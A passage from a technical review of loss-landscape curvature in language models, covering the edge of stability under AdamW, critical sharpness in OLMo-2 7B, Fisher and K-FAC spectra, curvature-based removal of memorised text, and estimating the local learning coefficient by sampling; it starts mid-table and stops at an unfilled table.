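| 787 million | 26 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

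The criterion holds at 88% of these checkpoints, although the paper's abstract states that the edge of convexity is "always observed". It holds less often at higher learning rates. For the smallest of the three models, it holds at 44 of 60 checkpoints across the six lowest peak learning rates.

Negative curvature weakened towards the end of training. In runs of the 43-million-parameter model, the smallest eigenvalue rose from about −850 to between −56 and −540 once the learning rate was below half its peak. The saddleness fell from about 0.09 to 0.03 or less.

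These eigenvalues belong to the preconditioned Hessian $P^{-1/2}HP^{-1/2}$, where $P$ is a diagonal matrix that holds Adam's running estimate of the size of each weight's gradient. This rescaling changes the eigenvalues but not how many of them are negative. The eigenvalue of −850 therefore implies that the ordinary Hessian also has a negative eigenvalue, so the weights are not at a minimum. But the ordinary Hessian need not have the same ratio, so a saddleness of 0.1 does not directly contradict Granziol's ratio of nearly four.

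The result may also explain why Pythia-12B's negative eigenvalues disappeared on a larger sample. If the true negative eigenvalues are only a few percent as large as the positive ones, more text would remove the exaggeration caused by the small sample and leave values that are hard to see in a plot or find in 20 Lanczos steps.

### The edge of stability

Training with learning rate $\eta$ should be stable only while the sharpness is below $2/\eta$, the step-size limit from the introduction. In 2021, Cohen and others found that when networks are trained on all their data at every step, the sharpness rises until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then oscillates around it, while the loss continues to fall over longer periods. They called the rise progressive sharpening and the oscillating phase the edge of stability.

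For AdamW the threshold applies to the preconditioned Hessian and is much higher. Momentum replaces the gradient with a running average, $m_{t+1}=\beta_1m_t+(1-\beta_1)g_t$. At the edge of stability, the weight overshoots at every step, so the gradient keeps changing sign. Successive gradients then mostly cancel in the average, which has only $(1-\beta_1)/(1+\beta_1)$ times the size of one gradient. For the usual $\beta_1=0.9$ that is 1/19, so Adam tolerates 19 times as much curvature. With weight decay of strength $\gamma$, the exact threshold is

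$$\lambda_{\max}=\Big(\frac2\eta-\gamma\Big)\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1},$$

as Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, derive. At a learning rate of 0.001 and $\gamma=0.1$, it is about 38,000. Without weight decay it would be only 2 higher.

Small batches lower the threshold, because the curvature in a given direction differs between batches. If it has mean $\bar a$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average squared displacement stays bounded under plain gradient descent only if

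$$1-2\eta\bar a+\eta^2(\bar a^2+\sigma^2)\le1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \eta\le\frac{2\bar a}{\bar a^2+\sigma^2}.$$

If half the batches have zero curvature along a direction and the other half have curvature $2\bar a$, the standard deviation across batches is $\sigma=\bar a$, and the largest stable learning rate is half the limit of $2/\bar a$ set by the mean curvature alone. Comparing the sharpness with $2/\eta$ is therefore not enough to tell whether ordinary training is at the edge of stability.

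Cai and colleagues simulate training from each checkpoint. They replace the loss on every batch with its quadratic approximation, add a penalty that cancels the estimated negative curvature, and run AdamW for 25 or 50 steps at several multiples of the actual learning rate, mostly from 0.6 to 1.4. They define $q$ as the smallest multiple at which the weights diverge, and consider a checkpoint to be at the edge of stability if $q$ is between 0.9 and 1.1. They varied the penalty at one checkpoint. Without the penalty, the simulation there had no sharp boundary between stable and unstable learning rates. A boundary appeared with a penalty of about 408, their estimate of the negative curvature, and was still visible at 600.

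### When is training at the edge?

At low and moderate learning rates, training is often at the edge of stability or slightly below it. In the table above, 57% to 63% of the checkpoints meet the criterion. For the 787-million-parameter model, $q$ was between 0.9 and 1.2 at 29 of 30 checkpoints.

Training can leave the edge of stability when batches are small. The 43-million-parameter model stayed near the edge at batch sizes of 512 and 1,024 sequences. At 256, it was near the edge only at the first checkpoints, and from step 3,600 on, no learning rate in the tested range was unstable. Cai and colleagues also scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so the effect can't be attributed to batch size alone.

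When the comparison was repeated on five datasets, the estimated batch size at which the average $q$ falls to 1.1 had a correlation of 0.95 with the critical batch size, the largest one that still gives a final loss within 0.3% of the best. Neither batch size was consistently smaller than the other, and five datasets are few for estimating a correlation.

A sudden drop in the learning rate raises the threshold, and the sharpness may or may not catch up. Cai and colleagues varied the peak learning rate and the size of the drop in the 43-million-parameter model:

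| Peak learning rate | Rate after the drop, relative to the peak | Later checkpoints at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 70% | 26 of 36 |
| 0.004 | 70% | 7 of 36 |
| 0.0005 | 70% | 0 of 36 |
| 0.002 | 60%, 45% or 30% | none |

Before the drop, nearly all checkpoints in these runs were at the edge. A fully trained model, whose learning rate has decayed to a small fraction of its peak, may therefore be well below the edge even if it was at the edge for most of training.

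Learning rates can also be too high for the edge of stability. At peak learning rates of 0.01 or more, only 12 of 90 checkpoints met the criterion, and at 38 of the 90 even the lowest simulated learning rate was unstable. Cai and colleagues associate this regime with rates far above the best one. But for the 787-million-parameter model, the best peak was 0.0025, and at that peak and the four higher ones, the learning rate exceeded the estimated threshold at 44 of 50 checkpoints. So even at the best peak, the learning rate must have exceeded the threshold at four or more of the ten checkpoints.

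The models also have a smaller vocabulary than commercial ones, with only 8,192 tokens. Adam divides by the typical gradient size, which is nearly zero for the embedding of a rare token. If that token appears in the test text, its embedding weights can dominate the largest eigenvalues. Cai and colleagues used a small vocabulary to limit this problem and removed 5.7% of the test sequences, mainly because of rare tokens. In a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 or more tokens, the measured sharpness could depend heavily on which rare words the sample contains.

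### Measuring sharpness with forward passes

Kalra and colleagues avoid Hessian-vector products altogether. They take the update direction $\Delta\theta$ that the optimiser would use and find the smallest learning rate at which a step in that direction raises the loss:

$$\eta_c=\inf\{\eta>0: L(\theta-\eta\,\Delta\theta)>L(\theta)\},\qquad \lambda_c=\frac2{\eta_c}.$$

They call $\lambda_c$ the critical sharpness. The search doubles or halves a starting guess until it finds an interval containing $\eta_c$, then bisects the interval until its ends differ by at most 1/16.

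For the two-weight loss at $a=b=0.9$, the gradient is $-0.342$ in each entry. The search doubles the learning rate from 0.1 until the loss rises, at 0.8. Bisection then tries 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.575, which narrows the interval to between 0.55 and 0.575. The midpoint gives $\lambda_c\approx3.56$, and the exact value is 3.58. The next search can start from this result, so it needs fewer evaluations. Kalra and colleagues report 5 to 6 forward passes per measurement after the first. Because forward passes need no derivatives, the method works with Flash Attention and with weights spread over many GPUs.

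If the loss is quadratic along the step, the critical sharpness equals the directional sharpness, which for plain gradient descent is

$$\lambda_{\text{dir}}=\frac{g^\top Hg}{g^\top g}=\frac{\sum_ic_i^2\lambda_i}{\sum_ic_i^2},$$

where $c_i$ is the component of the gradient $g$ along the $i$-th eigenvector. This is the same kind of weighted average as the first step of Lanczos, with the gradient in place of a random probe. It can never exceed the largest eigenvalue. If 10% of the gradient's squared length lies along an eigenvalue of 10,000 and the rest lies in flat directions, it is 1,000. For Adam the formula holds approximately, with the preconditioned Hessian and gradient. In the two-weight example it gives 2.86 instead of 3.58, because the loss rises faster than a quadratic beyond the minimum.

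The critical sharpness cannot show whether a model is at a minimum, since negative eigenvalues only lower the average. It can also change without the eigenvalues changing, if the gradient turns towards steeper directions. In small image classifiers trained on all the data at every step, the largest eigenvalue rose steadily, while the critical sharpness was almost constant at first and then jumped. With smaller batches, both rose gradually.

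The two measures agreed better in a GPT-style model with about 100 million weights. The largest preconditioned eigenvalue fell during learning-rate warmup, stayed at the AdamW threshold while the rate was constant, and rose as the rate decayed. The critical sharpness followed the same pattern at a lower level.

### Sharpness in OLMo-2 7B

Kalra and colleagues then measured critical sharpness in OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. Critical sharpness fell quickly early in pretraining, then rose through the rest of the 4 trillion tokens and through mid-training, a final stage of 50 billion tokens with more specialised text. The learning rate fell for most of this time, which raised the threshold, so we would expect sharpness to increase based on the smaller experiments.

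Kalra and colleagues' measurements are more reliable for the trend in preconditioned curvature than for its level. To save computation, they used batches of about 65,000 tokens instead of the original 4 million. A batch 60 times smaller makes the sampling noise in the gradient about eight times larger, which inflates Adam's estimate of gradient sizes and lowers the preconditioned curvature. They also lacked the original optimiser state, so they rebuilt it over 100 steps without updating the weights and averaged the measurements over the next 100. The result therefore shows progressive sharpening in a 7-billion-parameter model, but not that the model trained at the edge of stability.

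Kalra and colleagues also used the search to choose data for further training. They computed the update from a mixture of mathematics and ordinary pretraining text, then measured how far the weights could move in that direction before the loss on a different text or task rose. With mostly mathematics in the mixture, the critical sharpness of the pretraining loss was about ten times that of the other tasks, so even small steps damaged the model's general abilities. The curves for the different tasks crossed at about 70% pretraining text. When they trained on such mixtures for a billion tokens, about 60% pretraining text gave the best compromise between mathematics and general knowledge.

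## What do Fisher measurements add to Hessian measurements?

Fisher measurements can show which directions in weight space a model's predictions depend on, and for what kinds of text. They are poor evidence about how many eigenvalues are zero, because the size of the text sample limits the rank of the estimated matrix. The Fisher has no negative eigenvalues, so it cannot be used to identify saddle points.

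### How many eigenvalues can a sample of text produce?

An empirical Fisher $\hat F$ computed from $N$ gradients has at most $N$ non-zero eigenvalues, because $\hat Fv=0$ for any direction $v$ orthogonal to all $N$ gradients, and a model with $n$ parameters has at least $n-N$ independent directions like this. With a million gradients from a 7-billion-parameter model, at least 99.98% of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, whether the weights are random or fully trained.

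The number of gradients depends on what each one covers. A million tokens in 500 sequences give a million gradients if the program computes one per predicted token, but only 500 if it sums the loss over each sequence first.

The limit for the true Fisher is looser. Each position can add up to the vocabulary size minus one to the rank, because the matrix $S$ from the introduction maps the vector of all ones to zero. This gives

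$$\operatorname{rank}F\le(\text{examples})\times(\text{tokens per example})\times(\text{vocabulary}-1).$$

For a vocabulary of 50,000, this bound exceeds 7 billion after about 140,000 positions, so with a larger sample it no longer forces any eigenvalues to be zero. Most of the additional eigenvalues may still be tiny. If a model gives 99% of its probability to 20 tokens, the other 49,980 have an average probability of $2\times10^{-7}$, and the matching eigenvalues of $S$ are about that small. Programs usually draw only one label per input from the model's predictions, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out. With one label per position, the rank is again at most the number of positions.

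The Hessian's rank is less limited by sample size than the empirical Fisher's. The loss on $T$ tokens depends on a single weight matrix only through the $T$ output vectors it produces, so the rank of the matrix's Hessian block is at most $T$ times the output width. For an MLP matrix with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, this limit stops forcing eigenvalues to be zero at 4,096 tokens, whereas the empirical Fisher needs 45 million gradients before its rank limit does the same.

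The 99.98% of eigenvalues that are zero in the empirical Fisher above therefore reflect the sample size, not the degeneracy of the model. If doubling the sample also doubles the number of non-zero eigenvalues, the sample size still determines the count.

### What theory predicts for wide random networks

$\hat F$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as a smaller $N\times N$ matrix. Let $R$ be the matrix whose columns are the gradients divided by $\sqrt N$, so that $\hat F=RR^\top$. The smaller matrix is $R^\top R$, whose entries are dot products between gradients, divided by $N$. The non-zero eigenvalues match because if $R^\top Rx=\lambda x$, multiplying both sides by $R$ gives $RR^\top(Rx)=\lambda(Rx)$. In the two-weight network at $a=b=1$, $R$ is the single column $\sqrt2\,(1,1)$, and $R^\top R$ is the number 4.

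Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, used this smaller matrix to study fully connected networks with random weights, squared-error loss and a large width $M$. In the limit of large width, the dot products take only two values for each of the $C$ outputs. One value, proportional to $\kappa_1$, is the squared length of a gradient. The other, proportional to $\kappa_2$, is the overlap between the gradients of one output on two different inputs. To leading order, the eigenvalues are then

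$$\alpha M\Big(\kappa_2+\frac{\kappa_1-\kappa_2}{N}\Big)\quad(C\text{ times}),\qquad \alpha M\,\frac{\kappa_1-\kappa_2}{N}\quad(C(N-1)\text{ times}),$$

and zero for all the rest. The constant $\alpha$ depends on the shape of the network, which has about $\alpha M^2$ weights.

Suppose $M=1{,}000$, $C=10$, $\alpha=2$, $\kappa_1=1$ and $\kappa_2=0.5$. The network has about two million weights, and the formulas give:

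| | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalues | 10 at 1,010 | 10 at 1,001 |
| Other non-zero eigenvalues | 990 at 10 | 9,990 at 1 |
| Zero eigenvalues | 1,999,000 | 1,990,000 |

The ten outliers hardly change with the sample, but the rest of the spectrum does. The mean eigenvalue is 0.01 in both columns. In general, as the network width $M$ increases, the mean shrinks as $1/M$ and the largest eigenvalue grows in proportion to $M$. The outlier directions are the average gradients of the ten outputs. The outliers require $\kappa_2>0$, which holds for networks with bias terms or activations such as ReLU.

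*Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2019), by the same group, extends the theory to softmax outputs. There are still $C$ large eigenvalues, but they no longer coincide. The proof guarantees only that each is at least the squared-error outlier times the average of $p(1-p)$ for some class. With ten equally likely classes, this lower bound is $1{,}010\times0.09\approx91$ in the example, and with 50,000 it would be about 0.02.

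The theory also assumes that the number of outputs stays fixed as the width grows, but a language model's vocabulary is typically several times larger than its width. The theory explains why a bulk and outliers can appear before training, but it does not predict how many outliers a language model has. When Karakida and colleagues trained a network on two classes, the largest softmax eigenvalue fell towards zero as the network became certain of every label. A language model never becomes that certain on ordinary text.

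### Fisher scores of individual weights

Until recently, most Fisher measurements on language models used only the diagonal. Each diagonal entry is the average squared gradient of one weight, called its Fisher score. The rank limit does not restrict the diagonal, because a single gradient can make every entry non-zero.

Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that a tiny fraction of the weights in BERT, GPT-2 and T5 had much higher scores than the rest, and that a minority of layers held most of these weights. They then perturbed parts of BERT in random directions and plotted the loss. Perturbing the half with the highest scores gave a much sharper loss surface than perturbing the half with the lowest scores. The effect was about the same for the top 0.25% of weights as for the top 40%. (Their weight counts are inconsistent: 220,000 weights for 0.25% implies a model of 88 million, 44 million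 for 40% implies 110 million, and the text says 160 million.)

Concentration on the diagonal implies concentration in the spectrum, because the $k$ largest eigenvalues of any symmetric matrix add up to at least as much as its $k$ largest diagonal entries. The converse is false, as the earlier example of a matrix with the same number in every position shows, so evenly spread Fisher scores would not show that the spectrum is flat.

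Scores computed from small samples rank the most important weights less reliably. With 1% of the WikiText data, the scores of the top 5% of BERT's weights had an average correlation of 0.92 with scores from the full dataset. With 0.1% of the data, the correlation was 0.76, and for the top 0.25% of weights it was 0.29.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

The Fisher block for one weight matrix is still too large to store, but it has a useful structure. If the matrix receives activations $a$ and the gradient with respect to its outputs is $g$, the gradient with respect to the weights is the outer product of $g$ and $a$. The block is therefore the average of $gg^\top\otimes aa^\top$. K-FAC assumes that $a$ and $g$ are independent and averages them separately:

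$$F_W\approx\mathbb E[gg^\top]\otimes\mathbb E[aa^\top]=G\otimes A .$$

Here $G$ is the gradient factor, not the Gauss-Newton matrix. K-FAC's eigenvalues are all the products $\lambda_i\mu_j$, where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $G$ and $\mu_j$ are those of $A$. For the MLP matrix with 45 million weights, the two factors contain about 138 million numbers, compared with $2\times10^{15}$ in the full block.

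EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of K-FAC but re-estimates each eigenvalue as the average squared gradient along its eigenvector. As *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains, this reproduces the exact diagonal of the block in K-FAC's coordinates. A matrix with two inputs and two outputs shows the difference. Suppose $a$ and $g$ are both $(1,0)$ on 60% of tokens and both $(0,1)$ on the other 40%:

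| Method | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| Exact Fisher | 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| K-FAC | 0.36, 0.24, 0.24, 0.16 |
| EK-FAC | 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0 |

K-FAC gives the correct trace but replaces two zero eigenvalues with 0.24, because it assigns activity to combinations of $a$ and $g$ that never occur. EK-FAC removes this error only if K-FAC's eigenvectors are correct. If the two kinds of token are equally common, $A$ and $G$ are both half the identity matrix, and any pair of perpendicular directions is a valid set of eigenvectors for each. If the program chooses directions at 45 degrees, EK-FAC gives four eigenvalues of 0.25, although the exact ones are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0.

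In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and others first applied EK-FAC to influence functions, using four language models with at least 810 million parameters. They set the damping to a tenth of each layer's mean eigenvalue. The effect of this damping depends on the spectrum. If the $k$-th largest eigenvalue for the 45-million-weight matrix were proportional to $1/k$, about 45% of the eigenvalues would be smaller than the damping. If it were proportional to $1/k^2$, 99.96% would be smaller, and the influence estimate in nearly all directions would depend mainly on the damping.

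Grosse and others tested their estimates against the proximal Bregman response function. This function measures how the model changes when one training example counts for more but a penalty keeps the weights and predictions close to their current values. Agreement with it supports the inverse-curvature calculation, but not the claim that retraining without the example would have the estimated effect.

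### Does the eigenvalue correction matter?

The evidence is mixed. Hong and colleagues compared each step of the approximation with exact curvature and found that better approximations consistently gave better influence scores. K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues accounted for most of the error. The experiments used small MLPs trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each eight pixels wide, so the result may not hold for transformers.

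Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. They checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly for related test questions. They used K-FAC without the eigenvalue correction because the correction did not clearly improve the results.

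This is only weak evidence against the correction. Sindlinger and colleagues compressed the gradients before computing K-FAC and rescaled every score to a cosine similarity. The curvature they used therefore describes a projection of the weights. Their test also measures whether the right sentences rank near the top, which large errors in small eigenvalues might not affect. A direct check would compare K-FAC's products $\lambda_i\mu_j$ with a Lanczos estimate for the same weight matrix of a language model.

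Neither correction restores the curvature between layers, which Yusupov and colleagues' Kronecker approximation is meant to keep. The method in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* avoids the problem by starting from EK-FAC and refining the result with repeated products of the Gauss-Newton matrix. Hong and colleagues say this refinement improves attribution over EK-FAC alone.

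### Is memorised text stored in flat directions?

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used K-FAC to look for the weights that OLMo-2 7B needs to recite memorised text. They computed the two K-FAC factors for its MLP matrices from about 20 million tokens, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Each K-FAC eigenvector has the same shape as the weight matrix, so they could split each matrix into components and sort these by curvature. In layers 23 to 25, they edited two of the three MLP matrices per layer, keeping the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleting the rest.

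They compared this edit with deleting small singular values of the weight matrices, which uses no data, and with BalancedSubnet, which learns which weights to remove from examples of memorised text. The first two columns show how often the model completed a memorised passage exactly:

| Edit | Training text | Historical quotations | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
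| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

The K-FAC edit removed most recitation, even of quotations that weren't used to choose the edit. But the singular-value edit did almost as well, so the 7-billion-parameter result is weak evidence that the curvature directions are special. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter model, where it left 27.7% of the quotations intact, compared with 39.6% for singular values, at a slightly lower perplexity. The deleted directions were not strictly flat, since deleting them raised perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84, which is an increase in loss of 0.18.

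The edit affected other abilities unequally. The edited model scored 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning, 93–99% on questions with the answer in the prompt, 74–86% on factual questions without the answer in the prompt, and 66–74% on mathematics. Merullo and colleagues can't say whether arithmetic depends on memorised sums or on precise mechanisms that few other tasks use.

These results seem to contradict earlier findings that the loss is especially sharp around individual memorised examples. Merullo and colleagues explain that each memorised example is sharp in its own direction, and that these directions "largely cancel in the average". Strictly, averaging dilutes them, because no term in the Fisher is negative and so they can't cancel. Suppose that 1,000 examples each have curvature 100 in a private direction and curvature 1 in a shared direction. The average curvature is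 then 0.1 in each private direction and still 1 in the shared one.

Dilution would also explain why the edit damaged rare facts more than common ones. Accuracy on one of the rarest types of fact, which company a chief executive runs, fell by 78% relative to the unedited model, while accuracy on the most common types hardly changed. The frequency ranking is approximate because it came from a related model with different training data.

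A near-zero Fisher eigenvalue does not show that a direction is useless, because the model may need it for a passage that occurs once in a billion tokens, and a sample of 20 million tokens would probably miss that passage. K-FAC also cannot identify the exact zeros of the sample matrix. For the MLP matrix with 45 million weights, a direct estimate from 20 million tokens would leave more than half of the eigenvalues at zero, but K-FAC estimates eigenvalues as products that can all be positive. Merullo and colleagues add that the smallest eigenvalues may be numerically unstable, although this does not affect their edit.

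Flat directions may be good places to store new knowledge. Feng, Lin and Kao (2026), in *Learning in the Fisher Subspace*, studied how to initialise LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small low-rank addition to its frozen weights. They tested 32 groups of directions in Llama2-7B on two question-answering benchmarks. Groups with low curvature on the new task, estimated with K-FAC, tended to give better results, and curvature predicted performance better than singular values did. However, they measured curvature with the empirical Fisher on data the model had not yet fitted, where it is least reliable as a substitute for the Hessian.

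### The Fisher metric on hidden states

Some recent work uses the name "Fisher" for a much smaller matrix. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, measures how a model's predictions change when its hidden state changes while the weights stay fixed. The hidden state $h$ is the vector of activations at some layer for one context. If $J_h$ contains the derivatives of the final hidden state with respect to $h$, the matrix is

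$$G_h=J_h^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}_{p}(w)\,J_h ,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}_p(w)$ is the covariance of the output weight vectors of the tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities. For a small change $\delta h$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is about $\tfrac12\,\delta h^\top G_h\,\delta h$. Picozzi checked this in 99 measurements on 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

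For a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, $G_h$ has about 17 million entries, and an ordinary computer can find all its eigenvalues. In models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the eigenvalues of the output matrix $\mathrm{Cov}_p(w)$, in standardised coordinates, fell roughly as $1/k$ from the 2nd to the 80th. Picozzi summarises such a spectrum by its effective dimension,

$$N_{\text{eff}}(\alpha)=\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\alpha},$$

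which counts eigenvalues well above $\alpha$ as 1 and those well below it as 0. For 80 eigenvalues $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\dots$ and $\alpha=0.1$, it is about 22.

Token probabilities largely determine this spectrum. Picozzi multiplied each token's probability by the squared distance of its output vector from the average. The sorted products predicted the 8th to 32nd eigenvalues of nine models to within a typical factor of 1.15 to 1.23, with no fitted parameters.

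These eigenvalues cannot replace the spectrum in weight space. For one prediction, if we count only a weight matrix's effect at the last position, its Fisher block is $G_s\otimes aa^\top$, where $G_s$ is the hidden-state metric at the matrix's outputs and $a$ is its input. For the MLP matrix above, at least 99.97% of the block's 45 million eigenvalues are zero because $aa^\top$ has rank one, even if the predictions respond to all 11,008 of the matrix's outputs. In the random networks that Karakida and colleagues analysed, the largest eigenvalue grows with width for the weights but stays constant for the hidden states.

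## What follows for singular-learning-theory analyses of language models?

A model's Hessian spectrum constrains but doesn't determine its complexity in singular learning theory. The theory measures complexity with the local learning coefficient (LLC), which depends on how the loss rises in every direction, including those where its second derivative is zero. Researchers estimate a language model's LLC by randomly sampling weights near the trained ones. For a very large model, the estimate would probably depend mostly on the billions of eigenvalues near zero, which the published spectra can't resolve.

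### What does the LLC measure?

Suppose the trained weights $w^*$ are at a local minimum of the population loss, which is the loss averaged over all possible text instead of a sample. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than $\varepsilon$. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC as the exponent $\lambda$ in

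$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

for small $\varepsilon$, where $m$ is a positive integer called the multiplicity. If $m=1$, halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so specifying a solution that precisely takes $\lambda$ more bits.

In a regular model with $d$ weights, all $d$ eigenvalues of the Hessian at the minimum are positive. The low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose axes all shrink as $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so its volume $V$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$ and the LLC is $d/2$. The sizes of the eigenvalues affect only the constant $c$. A regular model with 70 billion weights would have an LLC of 35 billion. Neural networks are singular, and their LLC can be much smaller.

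The LLC comes from Bayesian statistics, where it helps determine how strongly a sample of $n$ data points favours one region of weights over another. The sample favours regions with lower free energy, which is approximately $nL_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n$, where $L_n(w^*)$ is the sample loss at the region's solution $w^*$ and $\lambda$ is the LLC. For example, suppose one solution has a loss of 1.00 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.99 and an LLC of 100. The simpler solution has the lower free energy until $n$ reaches about 104,000, after which the more accurate one does.

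### How much does the Hessian determine?

Three losses with two weights show the relationship:

- The loss $(ab-1)^2$ at $a=b=1$ has eigenvalues 4 and 0. The low-loss region is a strip around the curve $ab=1$ with a width proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so the LLC is 1/2.
- The loss $a^2+b^4$ has eigenvalues 2 and 0 at its minimum. The region extends about $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ along $a$ and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ along $b$, so its area is proportional to $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ and the LLC is 3/4.
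- The loss $a^2b^2$ has two zero eigenvalues at the origin. The region $|ab|<\sqrt\varepsilon$ is shaped like a cross, with an area of $4\sqrt\varepsilon\,(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon)$ inside the square $|a|,|b|\le1$. The LLC is 1/2 and the multiplicity is 2.

The first two losses have Hessians of the same rank but different LLCs. In the third case, the LLC is nonzero even though the Hessian is zero.

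In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) explain why the LLC is always at least half the Hessian's rank $r$. A change of variables near the minimum splits the loss into a quadratic function of $r$ variables and another function of the remaining $d-r$. The LLC is the sum of the two parts' LLCs, and the quadratic part contributes $r/2$.

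There is also an upper limit. At a minimum, the second part can't have a cubic leading term, because it would then be negative on one side. It therefore rises no faster than the fourth power of the distance, and each of its variables adds at most 1/4. Together,

$$\frac r2\;\le\;\lambda\;\le\;\frac r2+\frac{d-r}4 .$$

The loss $(ab-1)^2$ is at the lower limit, and the other two are at the upper limit. If a model with 70 billion weights were at a minimum with exactly 50 non-zero eigenvalues, its LLC could be anywhere from 25 to 17.5 billion.

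For networks with one hidden layer, Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives an upper bound on the local learning coefficient. The bound equals half the rank of the Fisher information, plus a term for redundant neurons that depends on which powers appear in the Taylor series of the activation function. When a network with one input, one output and six hidden neurons has all 12 weights at zero, and the correct output is always zero, the Hessian is zero for any activation function that Kurumadani considers. But the bound is 1.2 for tanh, whose series contains only odd powers, and 1.375 for swish, whose series begins with the first, second and fourth powers. For networks with one input, the bound agrees with exact values from earlier work.

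Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC also stays the same under smooth, invertible changes of variables. For $(ab-1)^2$, the LLC is 1/2 everywhere on the curve $ab=1$, although the largest Hessian eigenvalue varies along the curve. In this respect, the LLC is a better measure of complexity than sharpness or the trace.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a large network. The method of Lau and colleagues instead draws weights from the distribution

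$$p(w)\propto\exp\Big(-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac\gamma2\|w-w^*\|^2\Big)$$

and measures how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb E[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\big).$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ is $1/\log n$ in the original theory. The localisation term, which contains $\gamma$, keeps the samples near $w^*$, so the estimate describes this solution and not a distant one.

Each sample comes from the previous one through a step that resembles training with added noise. With step size $\epsilon$, the step is

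$$w\leftarrow w-\frac\epsilon2\big(n\beta\nabla L(w)+\gamma(w-w^*)\big)+\text{Gaussian noise of variance }\epsilon ,$$

where a small batch of data supplies the gradient. This method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), needs only ordinary gradients and no Hessian-vector products.

In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have no activation functions between their weight matrices and whose learning coefficients are known from theory. The estimates agreed with the theoretical values for networks with up to 100 million weights. In a small ReLU network, the estimates also agreed almost exactly with those from a slower sampler that uses all the data at every step.

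The linear networks only partly test whether the estimator can detect degeneracy beyond the Hessian. When the weight matrices are random and have full rank, the equally good solutions nearby form a smooth surface, like the curve $ab=1$. The LLC is then half the Hessian's rank, so accurately counting the nonzero eigenvalues would give the same result. However, the experiments reduced the rank of about half the matrices, which can create points where the solutions don't form a smooth surface.

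The localisation term is a substitute for restricting the samples to a small region around $w^*$. Lau and colleagues conjecture that both give the same coefficient under suitable conditions on $\gamma$, but they haven't proved this or identified the conditions.

### What does the estimator return if the loss is quadratic?

Suppose the loss near $w^*$ is exactly quadratic and its Hessian has eigenvalues $h_1,\dots,h_d$. Along the $i$-th eigenvector, the samples then have a Gaussian distribution with variance $1/(n\beta h_i+\gamma)$. The average loss rises by half the sum of $h_i$ times this variance, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives

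$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\sum_i\frac{n\beta h_i}{n\beta h_i+\gamma}=\frac12\sum_i\frac{h_i}{h_i+\tau},\qquad \tau=\frac{\gamma}{n\beta}.$$

This is a soft count of the eigenvalues above the threshold $\tau$, and equals half the effective dimension that Picozzi computed for hidden states. An eigenvalue $h_i$ adds 1/2 if it is much larger than $\tau$ and $h_i/(2\tau)$ if it is much smaller. If all the eigenvalues are that small, the estimate is the trace of the Hessian divided by $2\tau$.

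The threshold has differed enormously between experiments. For linear networks with a million or more weights, Lau and colleagues used $\gamma=1$ and a million data points, so $n\beta\approx72{,}400$ and $\tau\approx0.000014$. For a small transformer, they used $\gamma=100$ and $\beta=1/\log100$. If $n$ was 100, which was the batch size in training, then $n\beta\approx21.7$ and $\tau\approx4.6$. Wang and colleagues used similar values of $n\beta$, 23 and 30, for a transformer of the same kind. The two losses have different units, so the thresholds aren't directly comparable, but the effect of the settings is clear from the three losses above. The table gives the estimator's exact average for each one, without sampling error:

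| Loss | Half the rank | LLC | Estimate, $\gamma=1$, $n\beta=72{,}400$ | Estimate, $\gamma=100$, $n\beta=21.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
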